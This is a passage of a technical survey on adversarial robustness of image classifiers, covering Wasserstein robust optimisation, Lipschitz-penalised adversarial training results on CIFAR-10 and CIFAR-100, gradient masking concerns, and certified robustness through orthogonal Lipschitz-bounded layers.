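$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q:\;W_p(Q,P)\le r}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[L(x)\big]$$

P is the distribution of the training data, which gives every training image the same probability. The Wasserstein distance W_p measures how far probability has to move to turn P into Q. For finite p, it is the p-th root of the average of the distance moved to the power p, where the average is over all the probability and the probability moves in the way that makes this average smallest. For p = ∞, it is the furthest that any of the probability has to move. The attacker here can change images but not labels.

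With p = ∞, every image can move by up to r, so the problem is ordinary adversarial training with ε = r. With p = 1, only the average distance is limited to r, so the attacker can leave most images unchanged and move a few by much more than r.

Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, showed that for many smooth losses and a small r, the worst-case loss is approximately

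$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x)\big]+r\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla L(x)\|_*^{\,q}\big]\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

Let gᵢ be the dual norm of the gradient at image i. Moving that image by a distance dᵢ raises its loss by at most about dᵢgᵢ, so the attacker tries to maximise the average of dᵢgᵢ while keeping the p-norm of the distances within r. By Hölder's inequality, this average is at most r times the q-norm of the gradient sizes. For a finite p above 1, the attacker reaches this bound by making dᵢ proportional to gᵢ to the power q − 1. For p = ∞, q is 1 and the penalty is the average gradient size. As p falls towards 1, q grows without bound and the penalty approaches the largest gradient size.

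Suppose there are three images with gradient sizes 1, 1 and 4, the loss is linear around each, and r = 0.1:

| Attacker | Distances moved | q-norm of gradient sizes | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = ∞ | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| p = 2 | 0.041, 0.041, 0.163 | 2.45 | 0.245 |
| p = 1 | 0, 0, 0.3 | 4 | 0.4 |

The p = 1 attacker moves the third image three times as far as the p = ∞ attacker can, and ignores the other two. The p = 2 attacker moves all three but concentrates on the steepest. Finlay and Oberman's attacker, who is penalised in proportion to the squared distance, does the same. Gao and colleagues solve the problem for finite p by replacing the budget with a penalty proportional to the distance raised to the power p, then choosing the coefficient so that the attacker uses exactly the original budget.

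Later work applies the same first-order expansion to neural networks. *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020) proposes it as a measure of robustness that does not depend on the network's architecture or on a particular attack algorithm. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) uses it for training, because solving the inner problem exactly involves searching over all distributions near the data.

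### When the penalty is exactly the Lipschitz constant

The last row of the table assumes that the p = 1 attacker stays where the loss is linear, but a small budget doesn't guarantee this. Moving a fraction m of the probability a distance D uses m^(1/p)·D of the budget. With r = 0.1 and D = 1, the attacker can move 10% of the probability if p = 1, and 1% if p = 2. If r falls to 0.01, the fractions are 1% and 0.01%.

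The gain from such a long move is proportional to r for p = 1, like the first-order penalty, but to r² for p = 2, which makes it negligible for small budgets. A p = 1 attacker can therefore exploit a steep place far from the data however small the budget is, so the largest gradient at the training images may underestimate the risk.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives conditions under which the Lipschitz constant captures it exactly. If the loss is convex and Lipschitz as a function of the input, and the input can be any point in ordinary n-dimensional space, then for every r

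$$\sup_{Q:\;W_1(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[L(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[L(x)\big]+r\,\mathrm{Lip}(L)$$

The logistic loss meets these conditions. In the earlier example with weights (3, −4) and a score of 1, the loss is 0.313 and its Lipschitz constant under the ℓ2 norm is 5. With r = 0.1, the p = ∞ attacker raises the loss to 0.474, whereas the formula for p = 1 gives 0.813.

To get close to 0.813, the attacker moves a small part of the probability a long way. Moving 1% of it by a distance of 10 lowers the score for that part from 1 to −49 and raises its loss to about 49, so the average loss becomes 0.800. Moving 0.1% by a distance of 100 makes the average loss 0.812. The average approaches 0.813 without reaching it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that there is usually no worst distribution, only a sequence of distributions in which less and less of the probability is moved further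 and further.

If the loss isn't convex, the formula still gives an upper bound, because no move of length D can raise the loss by more than D times the Lipschitz constant. But the bound can be far too high. Suppose there is one training point, and the loss is 0 up to a distance of 1 from it, rises to 1 over the next 0.1, and stays at 1 beyond that. The Lipschitz constant is 10, so with r = 0.1 the formula gives a rise of 1. But the attacker has to cross the flat stretch before the loss starts to rise. The attacker's best option is to move one eleventh of the probability a distance of 1.1, which raises the average loss by only 0.091.

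For a finite training set and a small budget, the exact rise is r times the steepest average climb from any training point to any other input. With a convex loss on an unbounded space, the average climb approaches the steepest slope as the other input moves farther away in the right direction, so the two quantities are equal.

Gao and colleagues prove the exact formula for linear models without assuming convexity, as long as the slope of the loss tends to its maximum far from the data. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) uses a similar condition for more general losses, requiring the loss to attain its Lipschitz constant at infinity. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) states that the exact formula generally fails for flexible models, and that the worst case depends heavily on where the loss is steepest.

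Image classifiers meet none of the sufficient conditions. Their loss isn't convex in the pixels, and pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no two CIFAR-10 images are more than √3072 (about 55) apart. For these models the Lipschitz formula is only an upper bound. It is also an upper bound for the p = ∞ attacker, because moving every image by at most r keeps the average distance moved within r.

When the attacker has a fixed budget for each image, as is usual, first-order theory supports penalising the average gradient norm, which weakens the case for penalising the maximum. A small maximum could protect every input, including the most vulnerable, but only if it is the maximum over all inputs. Networks that limit their Lipschitz constant by construction guarantee such a bound, but a penalty does not.

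### Worst case adversarial training

Finlay and colleagues added the maximum to one-step adversarial training in 2018 and called the result worst case adversarial training. To first order, the objective for a batch of images is

$$\operatorname{average}\,L(x_i)\;+\;\varepsilon\,\operatorname{average}\,\|\nabla L(x_i)\|_*\;+\;\lambda\,\max_i\|\nabla L(x_i)\|_*$$

The first two terms are the ordinary loss and the total variation penalty that one-step attacks produce. The third is λ times the size of the largest input gradient in the batch, which requires computing the gradient's size for every image. As with the average, finite differences reduce the computation needed. Finlay and colleagues report that adversarial training and Lipschitz regularisation increase training time by a factor of four or less.

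They used ε = 0.01, λ = 0.1 and batches of 128 images, and didn't tune the two weights. Each image's gradient has a weight of 0.01/128 in the average term, while the largest gradient in the batch has an additional weight of 0.1 from the maximum term, 1,280 times as large. The Lipschitz term acts on only one image in each batch, and on a different image in the next.

Because the maximum covers only one batch, the strength of the penalty depends on the batch size. In the earlier example of three images with gradient sizes 1, 1 and 4, batches of one image give an average maximum of (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2, so the term is another total variation penalty. With batches of two, the three possible pairs have maxima of 1, 4 and 4, which average 3. The maximum is always 4 only when the batch contains all three images.

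At a realistic batch size of 128, a random batch contains an image from the steepest 1% of the training set about 72% of the time, and one from the steepest 0.1% about 12% of the time. The Lipschitz term therefore penalises a value between the average and the maximum gradient, and we should expect it to lower both.

Even the largest gradient norm over the whole training set would usually underestimate the Lipschitz constant, because the function may be steeper between the images. Finlay and colleagues warn that it can be a "gross underestimate", but later in the same paper they describe sampling gradients on the test images as an accurate way to estimate the constant. Using test images avoids the bias of measuring on data the network has fitted, but almost all of the input space still goes unsampled.

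In their experiments, the largest gradient of the networks' outputs on the test images was at most about 14. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices, which gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, produced values between 10¹² and 10²³. The true constants could be anywhere between the largest measured gradients and these upper bounds.

The training data limit how small the Lipschitz constant can be. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are about 2.75 apart in ℓ2 distance. A function that outputs exactly 1 for the right class and 0 for the others at every training image must change by 1 over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 1/2.75 = 0.364. A classical theorem on extending functions shows that, with a suitable choice of norms, a function with this constant exists, though a given network may be unable to represent it. The corresponding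 value is 0.417 for MNIST and 1.245 for CIFAR-100, after removing duplicate images with conflicting labels.

Finlay and colleagues' sampled estimates for CIFAR-10 are well above the value for the data, although they consider their estimates to be in close agreement with the data values. The undefended network's estimate was 13.7, nearly 38 times the data value, and the Lipschitz term lowered it to 2.14, still almost six times the data value.

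### Results on CIFAR-10

Two 2018 papers with overlapping authors report the experiments. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* covers three architectures, and *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* covers one of them, a 34-layer ResNeXt, in more detail. Both report errors instead of accuracies. The median distance is the ℓ2 perturbation size just large enough to fool the network on half of the test images.

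| Training of the ResNeXt on CIFAR-10 | Clean error | Median distance | Error at ℓ2 budget 0.1 | Average loss gradient | Largest loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.07% | 0.09 | 53.98% | 1.90 | 85.2 |
| FGSM | 3.87% | 0.19 | 23.26% | 1.10 | 35.8 |
| Lipschitz term only, λ = 0.1 | 4.28% | 0.21 | 19.13% | not reported | 21.4 |
| ℓ2 total variation, ε = 0.01 | 3.58% | 0.30 | 13.54% | 0.59 | 32.1 |
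| The same with λ = 0.1 | 4.13% | 0.31 | 12.52% | 0.55 | 14.1 |
| ε = 0.1 with λ = 0.1 | 5.37% | 0.48 | 10.31% | 1.19 | 32.0 |
| ε = 0.1 with λ = 1 | 5.98% | 0.52 | 10.95% | 1.02 | 18.5 |

For the network with ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the ResNeXt paper gives a largest loss gradient of 4.10, while the three-architecture paper gives 14.10 for what is evidently the same network. The smaller figure must be a misprint. The largest ℓ1 norm of that network's loss gradient was 483.84, and the ℓ1 norm of a CIFAR-10 gradient is at most √3072 times its ℓ2 norm, so the largest ℓ2 norm is at least 8.7.

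Used alone, the Lipschitz term more than doubles the median distance of the undefended network and raises clean error by 0.2 points. It helps much less when added to the total variation penalty. The largest gradient falls from 32.1 to 14.1, but the median distance rises only from 0.30 to 0.31, and clean error rises by about half a point.

The median can miss changes in the most vulnerable images, which the Lipschitz term is supposed to protect, so errors at the small budget of 0.1 are a better test. Without the term, this attack fooled the network on 9.96% of test images that it had classified correctly when clean, compared with 8.39% with the term. However, the term also caused more errors on clean images, so robust accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

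The other two architectures, an all-convolutional network and a ResNet-34, show much the same pattern. For the all-convolutional network, adding the Lipschitz term to the ℓ2 total variation penalty left the median distance at 0.29 and reduced the largest loss gradient from 6.15 to 5.11. For the ResNet-34, it raised the median distance from 0.25 to 0.28 and reduced the largest loss gradient from 18.25 to 12.61.

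### Results on CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes. Here the Lipschitz term was more useful:

| Training of the ResNeXt on CIFAR-100 | Clean error | Median distance | Error at ℓ2 budget 0.1 | Average loss gradient | Largest loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 21.24% | 0.047 | 74.18% | 5.19 | 93.8 |
| FGSM | 22.06% | 0.088 | 53.09% | 2.97 | 34.6 |
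| Lipschitz term only | 21.97% | 0.108 | 47.64% | not reported | 25.5 |
| ℓ2 total variation | 21.57% | 0.086 | 53.77% | 2.86 | 44.8 |
| ℓ2 total variation with Lipschitz term | 21.73% | 0.112 | 46.79% | 2.10 | 27.6 |

Adding the Lipschitz term to the total variation penalty increased the median distance by 30% and reduced the error at a budget of 0.1 by seven points. The Lipschitz term alone did almost as well as the combination and better than either form of adversarial training alone. This contradicts Finlay and colleagues' general statement that adversarial training is the most effective individual defence. Their statement does hold for the ResNeXt on CIFAR-10, leaving aside a change to the network's last layer.

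The results don't establish that penalising the maximum is better on CIFAR-100, because λ was ten times ε and neither was tuned. A stronger total variation penalty might have done as well.

The term may have mattered more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 because it reduced the average gradient more there. On CIFAR-100, adding it divided the average gradient by 1.36 and multiplied the median distance by 1.30. On CIFAR-10, it divided the average by 1.07 and multiplied the distance by 1.03, even though the largest gradient fell further than on CIFAR-100. On both datasets, the median distance grew roughly in proportion to the fall in the average gradient, as the theory predicts for an attacker with a fixed budget per image.

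Finlay and colleagues similarly report that the median distance is inversely proportional to the model's total variation. This does not hold for their stronger penalties. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 with λ fixed at 0.1 increased the median distance on CIFAR-10 from 0.31 to 0.48, but it also doubled the average loss gradient and raised the largest from 14.1 to 32.0. The average gradient of the model's outputs was 0.47, compared with 0.37 for the undefended network. Gradient sizes at the test images therefore cannot explain why this network was harder to attack. Larger margins or less curvature around the images might explain it, but neither paper measured them.

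### The tanh layer

According to the abstract of the three-architecture paper, worst case adversarial training improves robustness on CIFAR-10 by 11% over the best previous result under the ℓ2 norm. The networks tested also have an extra layer between the scores and the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, so the improvement may not be due to the Lipschitz term alone.

The layer first normalises the scores, then replaces each score z with t·tanh(z/t), where t is a single number that the network learns. This barely changes small scores and keeps every score between −t and t. The function's slope is 1 at z = 0 and about 0.01 at z = 3t, so the layer almost blocks the gradient when a score is large.

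For the ResNeXt on CIFAR-10, the errors under attack were:

| Training | Error at ℓ2 budget 1.5 | Error at ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 100% |
| Lipschitz term only | 100% | 99.96% |
| Tanh layer only | 87.75% | 73.33% |
| Tanh layer and Lipschitz term | 78.42% | 72.46% |
| ℓ2 total variation and Lipschitz term | 99.89% | 98.10% |
| Tanh layer and ℓ2 total variation | 87.19% | 62.44% |
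| Tanh layer, ℓ2 total variation and Lipschitz term | 78.59% | 63.82% |

The 11 points are the difference between an error of 78.42% and the 89.9% that Qian and Wegman had reported for a network designed not to increase the distance between inputs. Neither network used adversarial training. Without the tanh layer, the Lipschitz term leaves the error at 100%. The layer alone lowers it to 87.75%, two points better than Qian and Wegman's network, and adding the Lipschitz term accounts for the other nine. When both networks are trained adversarially, the advantage shrinks to one point, 78.59% against 79.6%.

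The other architectures did not show the same nine-point improvement. At this budget, adding the Lipschitz term to the tanh layer lowered the ResNet-34's error from 97.41% to 94.47% but raised the all-convolutional network's error from 89.51% to 90.80%.

The tests were not identical either. Qian and Wegman used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which Finlay and colleagues had good evidence to consider weaker than their own PGD attack. The ResNeXt with ε = 0.01, λ = 0.1 and no tanh layer had an error of 90.8% at a distance of 1.5 under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 99.89% under PGD. This nine-point gap is nearly as large as the claimed improvement. The difference in attacks favours Finlay and colleagues here, since PGD might have raised the error of Qian and Wegman's network too.

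The tanh layer itself raises a more serious doubt. With ordinary training and this layer, the ResNeXt still classified 26.7% of test images correctly under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, compared with 1.1% for the undefended network in Finlay and Oberman's later tests. The tanh network also had a larger maximum loss gradient than the network with the ℓ2 total variation penalty, 43.7 against 32.1, so a smaller maximum gradient doesn't explain its apparent robustness.

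A layer that flattens large scores could easily cause gradient masking, which the reported PGD errors for these networks would not reveal. Limiting the scores may also be useful, because it stops the network from becoming so confident that the loss gradient vanishes. Testing the same networks with attacks that don't use gradients would help separate the two effects.

Finlay and colleagues also say the layer consistently improves robustness with almost no downside. This is true of their CIFAR-10 networks that use no other defence. On CIFAR-100, however, adding the layer to the undefended ResNet-34 raised its clean error from 27.42% to 40.72% and reduced its median distance from 0.026 to 0.015.

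### Comparison with training on PGD attacks

Against ℓ∞ attacks at the usual budget of 8/255, worst-case adversarial training did far worse than the PGD-trained network of Mądry et al., which had an error of 54.2%. The ResNeXt networks without the tanh layer misclassified more than 90% of the images at every setting. The all-convolutional network did somewhat better, with errors of 83.10% for ℓ2 total variation with the Lipschitz term and 81.13% without it.

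The best ResNeXt with the tanh layer had an error of 62.44%. The text of the three-architecture paper attributes this result to a network with Lipschitz regularisation, but its table shows that the network had only the tanh layer and the total variation penalty. Adding the Lipschitz term raised the error slightly, to 63.82%.

The training attacks explain some of the shortfall. They took a single step and moved each image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.01, whereas changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves it by 1.74. Finlay and colleagues expected multi-step training to improve the results. Their networks also kept more of their accuracy on clean images, with errors of around 4% to 6%, compared with nearly 13% for the PGD-trained network.

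At an ℓ2 budget of 100/255, or about 0.39, Finlay and colleagues report errors of 36% to 37% for their networks with ε = 0.1 and about 90% for the PGD-trained network. The PGD-trained network was at a disadvantage because it had trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Even so, 90% looks high, given that a similarly trained network withstood an average perturbation of 0.74 in Finlay and Oberman's later tests.

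All these attacks predate AutoAttack, but the ResNeXt paper included the gradient-free Boundary attack and found PGD generally stronger under the ℓ2 norm. This is some evidence against gradient masking in the networks without the tanh layer. There are no comparable figures for the networks with that layer.

The preprint listing of the three-architecture paper marks a later version as withdrawn. Much of that paper's material, including the main ResNeXt measurements, also appears in the other paper. In their 2019 work on scalable regularisation, Finlay and Oberman replaced the maximum with the average squared gradient, which depends on every image in the batch.

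### Steep gradients as a warning sign

The ResNeXt paper also used large gradients to detect attacks. An attack that increases the loss by following its gradient tends to move an image to where the function is steep, so a classifier could reject any image where its outputs have an unusually large gradient. The gradient of the loss would not work for this, because computing it requires the correct label.

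Finlay and colleagues set the threshold at 2.45, aiming to reject 5% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, this threshold rejected 6% of clean test images, 96% of those perturbed by PGD, and all of those perturbed by the Boundary or Carlini–Wagner attacks.

They then adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack to evade the detector by adding a penalty on the size of the gradient, which steered the search towards adversarial examples in flatter regions. This attack escaped detection 78% of the time but needed a median ℓ2 perturbation of 0.81, compared with 0.31 for ordinary PGD. The detector therefore made successful attacks larger instead of preventing them, and 0.81 is still less than half the ℓ2 length of a full ℓ∞ perturbation at 8/255.

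### Steep pairs and graphs

Adversarial Lipschitz regularisation tries to catch rises that begin a short distance from an image by measuring the slope between two points. For each training input, it searches for a perturbation δ that makes the ratio

$$\frac{|u(x+\delta)-u(x)|}{\|\delta\|}$$

as large as possible, and penalises large ratios. Suppose u is 0 up to a distance of 0.1 from x and then rises steadily to 1 at a distance of 0.2. The gradient at x is zero, so a gradient penalty does nothing. The ratio at a distance of 0.2 is 1/0.2 = 5, so the new penalty acts on the rise, though it still underestimates the true slope of 10.

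If the search covered the whole input space and u were the loss, the largest upward ratio from any training point would determine the p = 1 attacker's gain for a small budget. In practice, the search can miss the steepest pair, as an attack can.

*Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing* (Krishnan et al., 2020) instead imposes the limit on a graph whose nodes are points in the input space and whose edges connect nearby points. The output may change along each edge by at most K times the edge's length. For example, if K = 1 and two connected points 0.5 apart have labels 0 and 1, their outputs can differ by at most 0.5, and outputs of 0.25 and 0.75 minimise the squared error.

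The constraint on each edge has a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that sets how strongly that edge smooths the function. If the output changes by less than the limit along an edge, the multiplier is zero and the edge has no effect. The method therefore smooths only where the function would otherwise be too steep, whereas Tikhonov regularisation smooths everywhere.

NeurIPS reviewers found the idea interesting but had concerns about its practicality. One difficulty with images is the size of the graph. A grid with only two values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would have more than 10⁹²⁴ nodes. A graph built on the training images alone is manageable, but it constrains the function only at those images, and an attacker can choose any point between them.

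## Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant and the guarantees they give

Penalising the largest gradient in each batch reduces the gradients measured but leaves the network's true Lipschitz constant unknown. A Lipschitz-bounded network is built so that the Lipschitz constant of its scores stays below a known number, usually 1. With this bound, a single run of the network on an image gives the margin needed to prove that no perturbation up to a certain length can change the answer.

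### From a margin to a guaranteed radius

Suppose the vector of class scores has Lipschitz constant L, using the ℓ2 norm for both inputs and scores. A perturbation δ then changes the scores by a vector Δ of length at most L‖δ‖. Let a be the predicted class and b any other class. The gap between their scores changes by Δₐ − Δ_b, which is at most √2 times the length of Δ. (The worst case is when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount.) The runner-up has the smallest gap to close, so the answer cannot change as long as

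$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{\text{margin}}{L\sqrt2}$$

The Jacobian penalty gave a bound of the same form, but only to first order. This bound holds exactly because L limits the slope everywhere, including between the image and its perturbed version.

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the guaranteed radius is 0.5/1.414 = 0.354. The usual benchmark radius is 36/255, or 0.141, which requires a margin of only 0.2. These are small budgets compared with those in adversarial training. An ℓ∞ change of size r to a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of up to √3072·r, so an ℓ2 certificate covers only a much smaller ℓ∞ budget:

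| Certified ℓ2 radius | Margin needed when L = 1 | ℓ∞ budget it covers on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 = 0.141 | 0.20 | 0.65/255 |
| 72/255 = 0.282 | 0.40 | 1.3/255 |
| 108/255 = 0.424 | 0.60 | 1.9/255 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 4.6/255 |
| 1.74 | 2.46 | 8/255 |

The factor √2 sometimes makes the certified radius smaller than necessary. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) bounds the gap between each pair of classes separately. It multiplies the norms of all layers but the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix. If those rows are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), their difference has length 0.28. The matrix has norm 1.4, so the general formula would use 1.4 × √2 = 1.98 instead, giving a radius about one seventh as large.

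The certificate is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. It equals that distance only if the margin falls at the fastest rate the Lipschitz bound allows all the way to the boundary. A network whose outputs change more slowly than the Lipschitz bound allows is therefore more robust than its certificates show.

### Why ordinary networks get no useful certificate

Every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, and the more accurate approximations were hard to apply beyond one or two layers, as Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues noted in *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (2021).

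The Lipschitz constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their constants, so an upper bound for a network is easy to obtain. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give a short proof in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The constant is 1 for ReLU, and for a linear layer it is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector.

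In the 2018 networks of Finlay and colleagues, this product was at least 10¹², far above any gradient they measured. Even with L = 10¹², a margin of 10 guarantees a radius of only 7 × 10⁻¹², while the smallest possible change to an ordinary image file is one pixel step of 1/255. The individual layers need not have large norms for this to happen, since 34 layers with a norm of 2.25 each give a product of about 10¹².

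The product of the layers' norms is so loose because it is computed as if each layer stretched most in the direction that the previous layers stretched most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of their norms is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

Scaling down all the scores would not increase the certified radius, because the margin would shrink along with the Lipschitz bound. A large margin alone does not show robustness either. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image. For an ordinary ResNet-56, it falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, whereas a Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

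The usual solution is to keep every layer's Lipschitz constant at 1, ideally with orthogonal weight matrices. A matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW equals the identity matrix I. Such a matrix preserves the length of every vector, since ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖². A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the bound of 1 is exact for the linear layers, however deep the network is.

### Penalties on the weights

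Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty for each weight matrix to the training loss:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^{\top}W-I\|_F^2$$

The penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step on this penalty alone, with the right step size, is one step of a classical method for making a matrix orthogonal:

$$W\;\leftarrow\;\tfrac12\,W\,(3I-W^{\top}W)$$

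Each singular value s of W is the factor by which W stretches one of its principal directions. Each iteration replaces s with s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Singular values that start between 0 and 1 converge to 1.

The penalty gives no strict guarantee because the classification loss keeps pulling the weights away from orthogonality. Only a few of these steps are practical after each weight update, so W ends up only approximately orthogonal. Small deviations compound over many layers. If each of 34 layers has norm 1.05, the bound is 5.3 instead of 1, and assuming L = 1 overstates the certified radius by the same factor. For convolutions, the method's proof of convergence also no longer holds.

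The product of upper bounds on the layer norms, computed after training, still gives a valid certificate. GloRo, a 2021 method by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, takes this approach. It estimates the norms during training, rewards margins that are large relative to the product of the norms, and computes certificates from the estimates.

Araujo and colleagues combined adversarial training with a penalty on the layer norms, adding a multiple of the logarithm of the norms' product to the loss on PGD images. To compute the norms quickly, they used the fact that a convolution amplifies each spatial frequency by a fixed factor. For example, the one-dimensional filter (−1, 2, −1) multiplies a pattern alternating between 1 and −1 by 4, and it amplifies no input by more than this, so its norm is 4.

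Their tests used 200-step PGD with ten restarts for ℓ∞ attacks and the Carlini–Wagner attack for ℓ2:

| Training | Clean | PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.4% | 42.6% | 33.4% |
| CIFAR-10, with norm penalty | 80.8% | 45.7% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 59.1% | 19.9% | 18.3% |
| CIFAR-100, with norm penalty | 55.2% | 21.5% | 22.6% |

Although the networks had trained on ℓ∞ attacks, the penalty helped more against ℓ2 attacks, which fits its use of ℓ2 norms. On ImageNet, it raised clean accuracy from 50.9% to 51.9% and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 11.8% to 12.3%. The method lowers the Lipschitz bound, but not enough to certify robustness, and it was not tested against AutoAttack.

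### Layers that cannot exceed 1

A parameterised layer builds the constraint into the network. Training adjusts an unconstrained matrix, and a fixed formula converts it into a weight matrix with norm at most 1. This bound holds for any value of the unconstrained matrix, provided the computer evaluates the formula accurately.

Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the simplest formula. It divides W by its spectral norm, usually estimated with the power method, which starts from a random vector, repeatedly multiplies it by WᵀW and rescales it to length 1. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the length of W times the vector approaches the norm. If W doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, and the starting vector has equal coordinates, the successive estimates are 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997, approaching the true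 norm of 2.

After exact normalisation, this matrix leaves the first coordinate unchanged and halves the second. Ten such layers reduce the second coordinate to about a thousandth of its size, so the network can hardly use it. Orthogonal layers avoid this because they do not shrink vectors in any direction.

One orthogonal layer is the block reflector of Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. Its free matrix V has fewer columns than rows, and its weight matrix is

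$$W=I-2V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$$

The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects any vector onto the space spanned by the columns of V. Multiplying a vector by W = I − 2P subtracts this projection twice, which reverses that part of the vector and leaves the rest alone. W is therefore a reflection and preserves length. Since P is symmetric and P² = P, we have WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P = I.

For example, if V is the single column (1, 2), then VᵀV = 5 and

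$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\-0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Both columns have length 1 and they are perpendicular. V needs fewer columns than rows because if it were square and invertible, W would always be −I and there would be nothing to learn.

Making each small filter in a convolution orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. Lai and colleagues therefore apply the Fourier transform to the image and the filters. If the image wraps around at its edges, the convolution becomes a separate matrix multiplication across the channels at each frequency. The layer uses the reflection formula for each matrix and transforms the result back. The Fourier transform preserves length up to a constant, so the whole operation is orthogonal. Padding the image with zeros limits the mixing of opposite edges.

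In the following table of other layers, θ is the free matrix, A = θ − θᵀ, and σ is ReLU. D is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the row sums of the absolute values of θᵀθ.

| Layer | Formula | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| AOL | θD^(−1/2) | Norm at most 1; orthogonal only if the columns of θ are perpendicular |
| BCOP | Repeated steps W(3I − WᵀW)/2 | Builds a convolution from several small orthogonal filters |
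| SOC | exp(A), as a truncated series | Truncation may break the bound |
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Needs a matrix inverse |
| LOT | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) | Finds the square root by iteration |
| Cholesky | θ(Cᵀ)⁻¹, with θᵀθ = CCᵀ and C triangular | For dense layers |
| CPL | x − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀσ(θx + b) | Residual layer that includes its activation |
| SLL | x − 2θD⁻¹σ(θᵀx + b) | Residual layer that includes its activation |
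| Sandwich | Pᵀσ(Qx + b), with P and Q from an extended Cayley transform | Includes its activation |

Some orthogonal layers cannot represent every orthogonal matrix. The block reflector produces only symmetric ones, so it cannot represent a rotation by 90 degrees. Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley transform never produces a matrix that reverses a vector (one with eigenvalue −1). Every block reflector reverses some vectors, so no matrix can be produced by both layers. Networks combine many layers, and in practice this difference seems to matter little.

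### An optimiser that never leaves the orthogonal matrices

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) train the orthogonal matrices directly. An ordinary gradient step would not keep them orthogonal. For example, if each step added 0.1 times the current matrix rotated by a quarter-turn, each step would stretch every vector by a factor of √1.01, and 1,000 steps would stretch it by a factor of about 145.

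The optimiser instead rotates the matrix. Let G be the ordinary gradient of the loss with respect to W. A small change S preserves orthogonality to first order only if WᵀS is antisymmetric, meaning that flipping it across its diagonal changes its sign. The method therefore keeps only the antisymmetric part of WᵀG and updates W by

$$W\;\leftarrow\;W\exp\!\Big(-\alpha\,\tfrac12\big(W^{\top}G-G^{\top}W\big)\Big)$$

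where α is the step size. The exponential of an antisymmetric matrix is a rotation, and an orthogonal matrix times a rotation is still orthogonal. LipNeXt uses a version of this update based on Adam, a common optimiser that adapts its step sizes.

Computing the matrix exponential exactly is slow, but the steps are small when training large networks. LipNeXt therefore uses the series I + A + A²/2 when the exponent A has Frobenius norm below 0.05, adds terms for larger exponents, and computes the full exponential when the norm is 1 or more. For a rotation in the plane with norm 0.05, the short series stretches vectors by about 2 parts in 10 million, which would add up to about 0.2% after 10,000 steps. To stop errors from accumulating, the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data. Without this correction, certified accuracy on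 CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 was 72.3% instead of 73.2%.

The optimiser works on matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution filters. LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel, and then mixes the channels again. The shifted channels are split equally between the four directions. Over many blocks, information spreads across the image.

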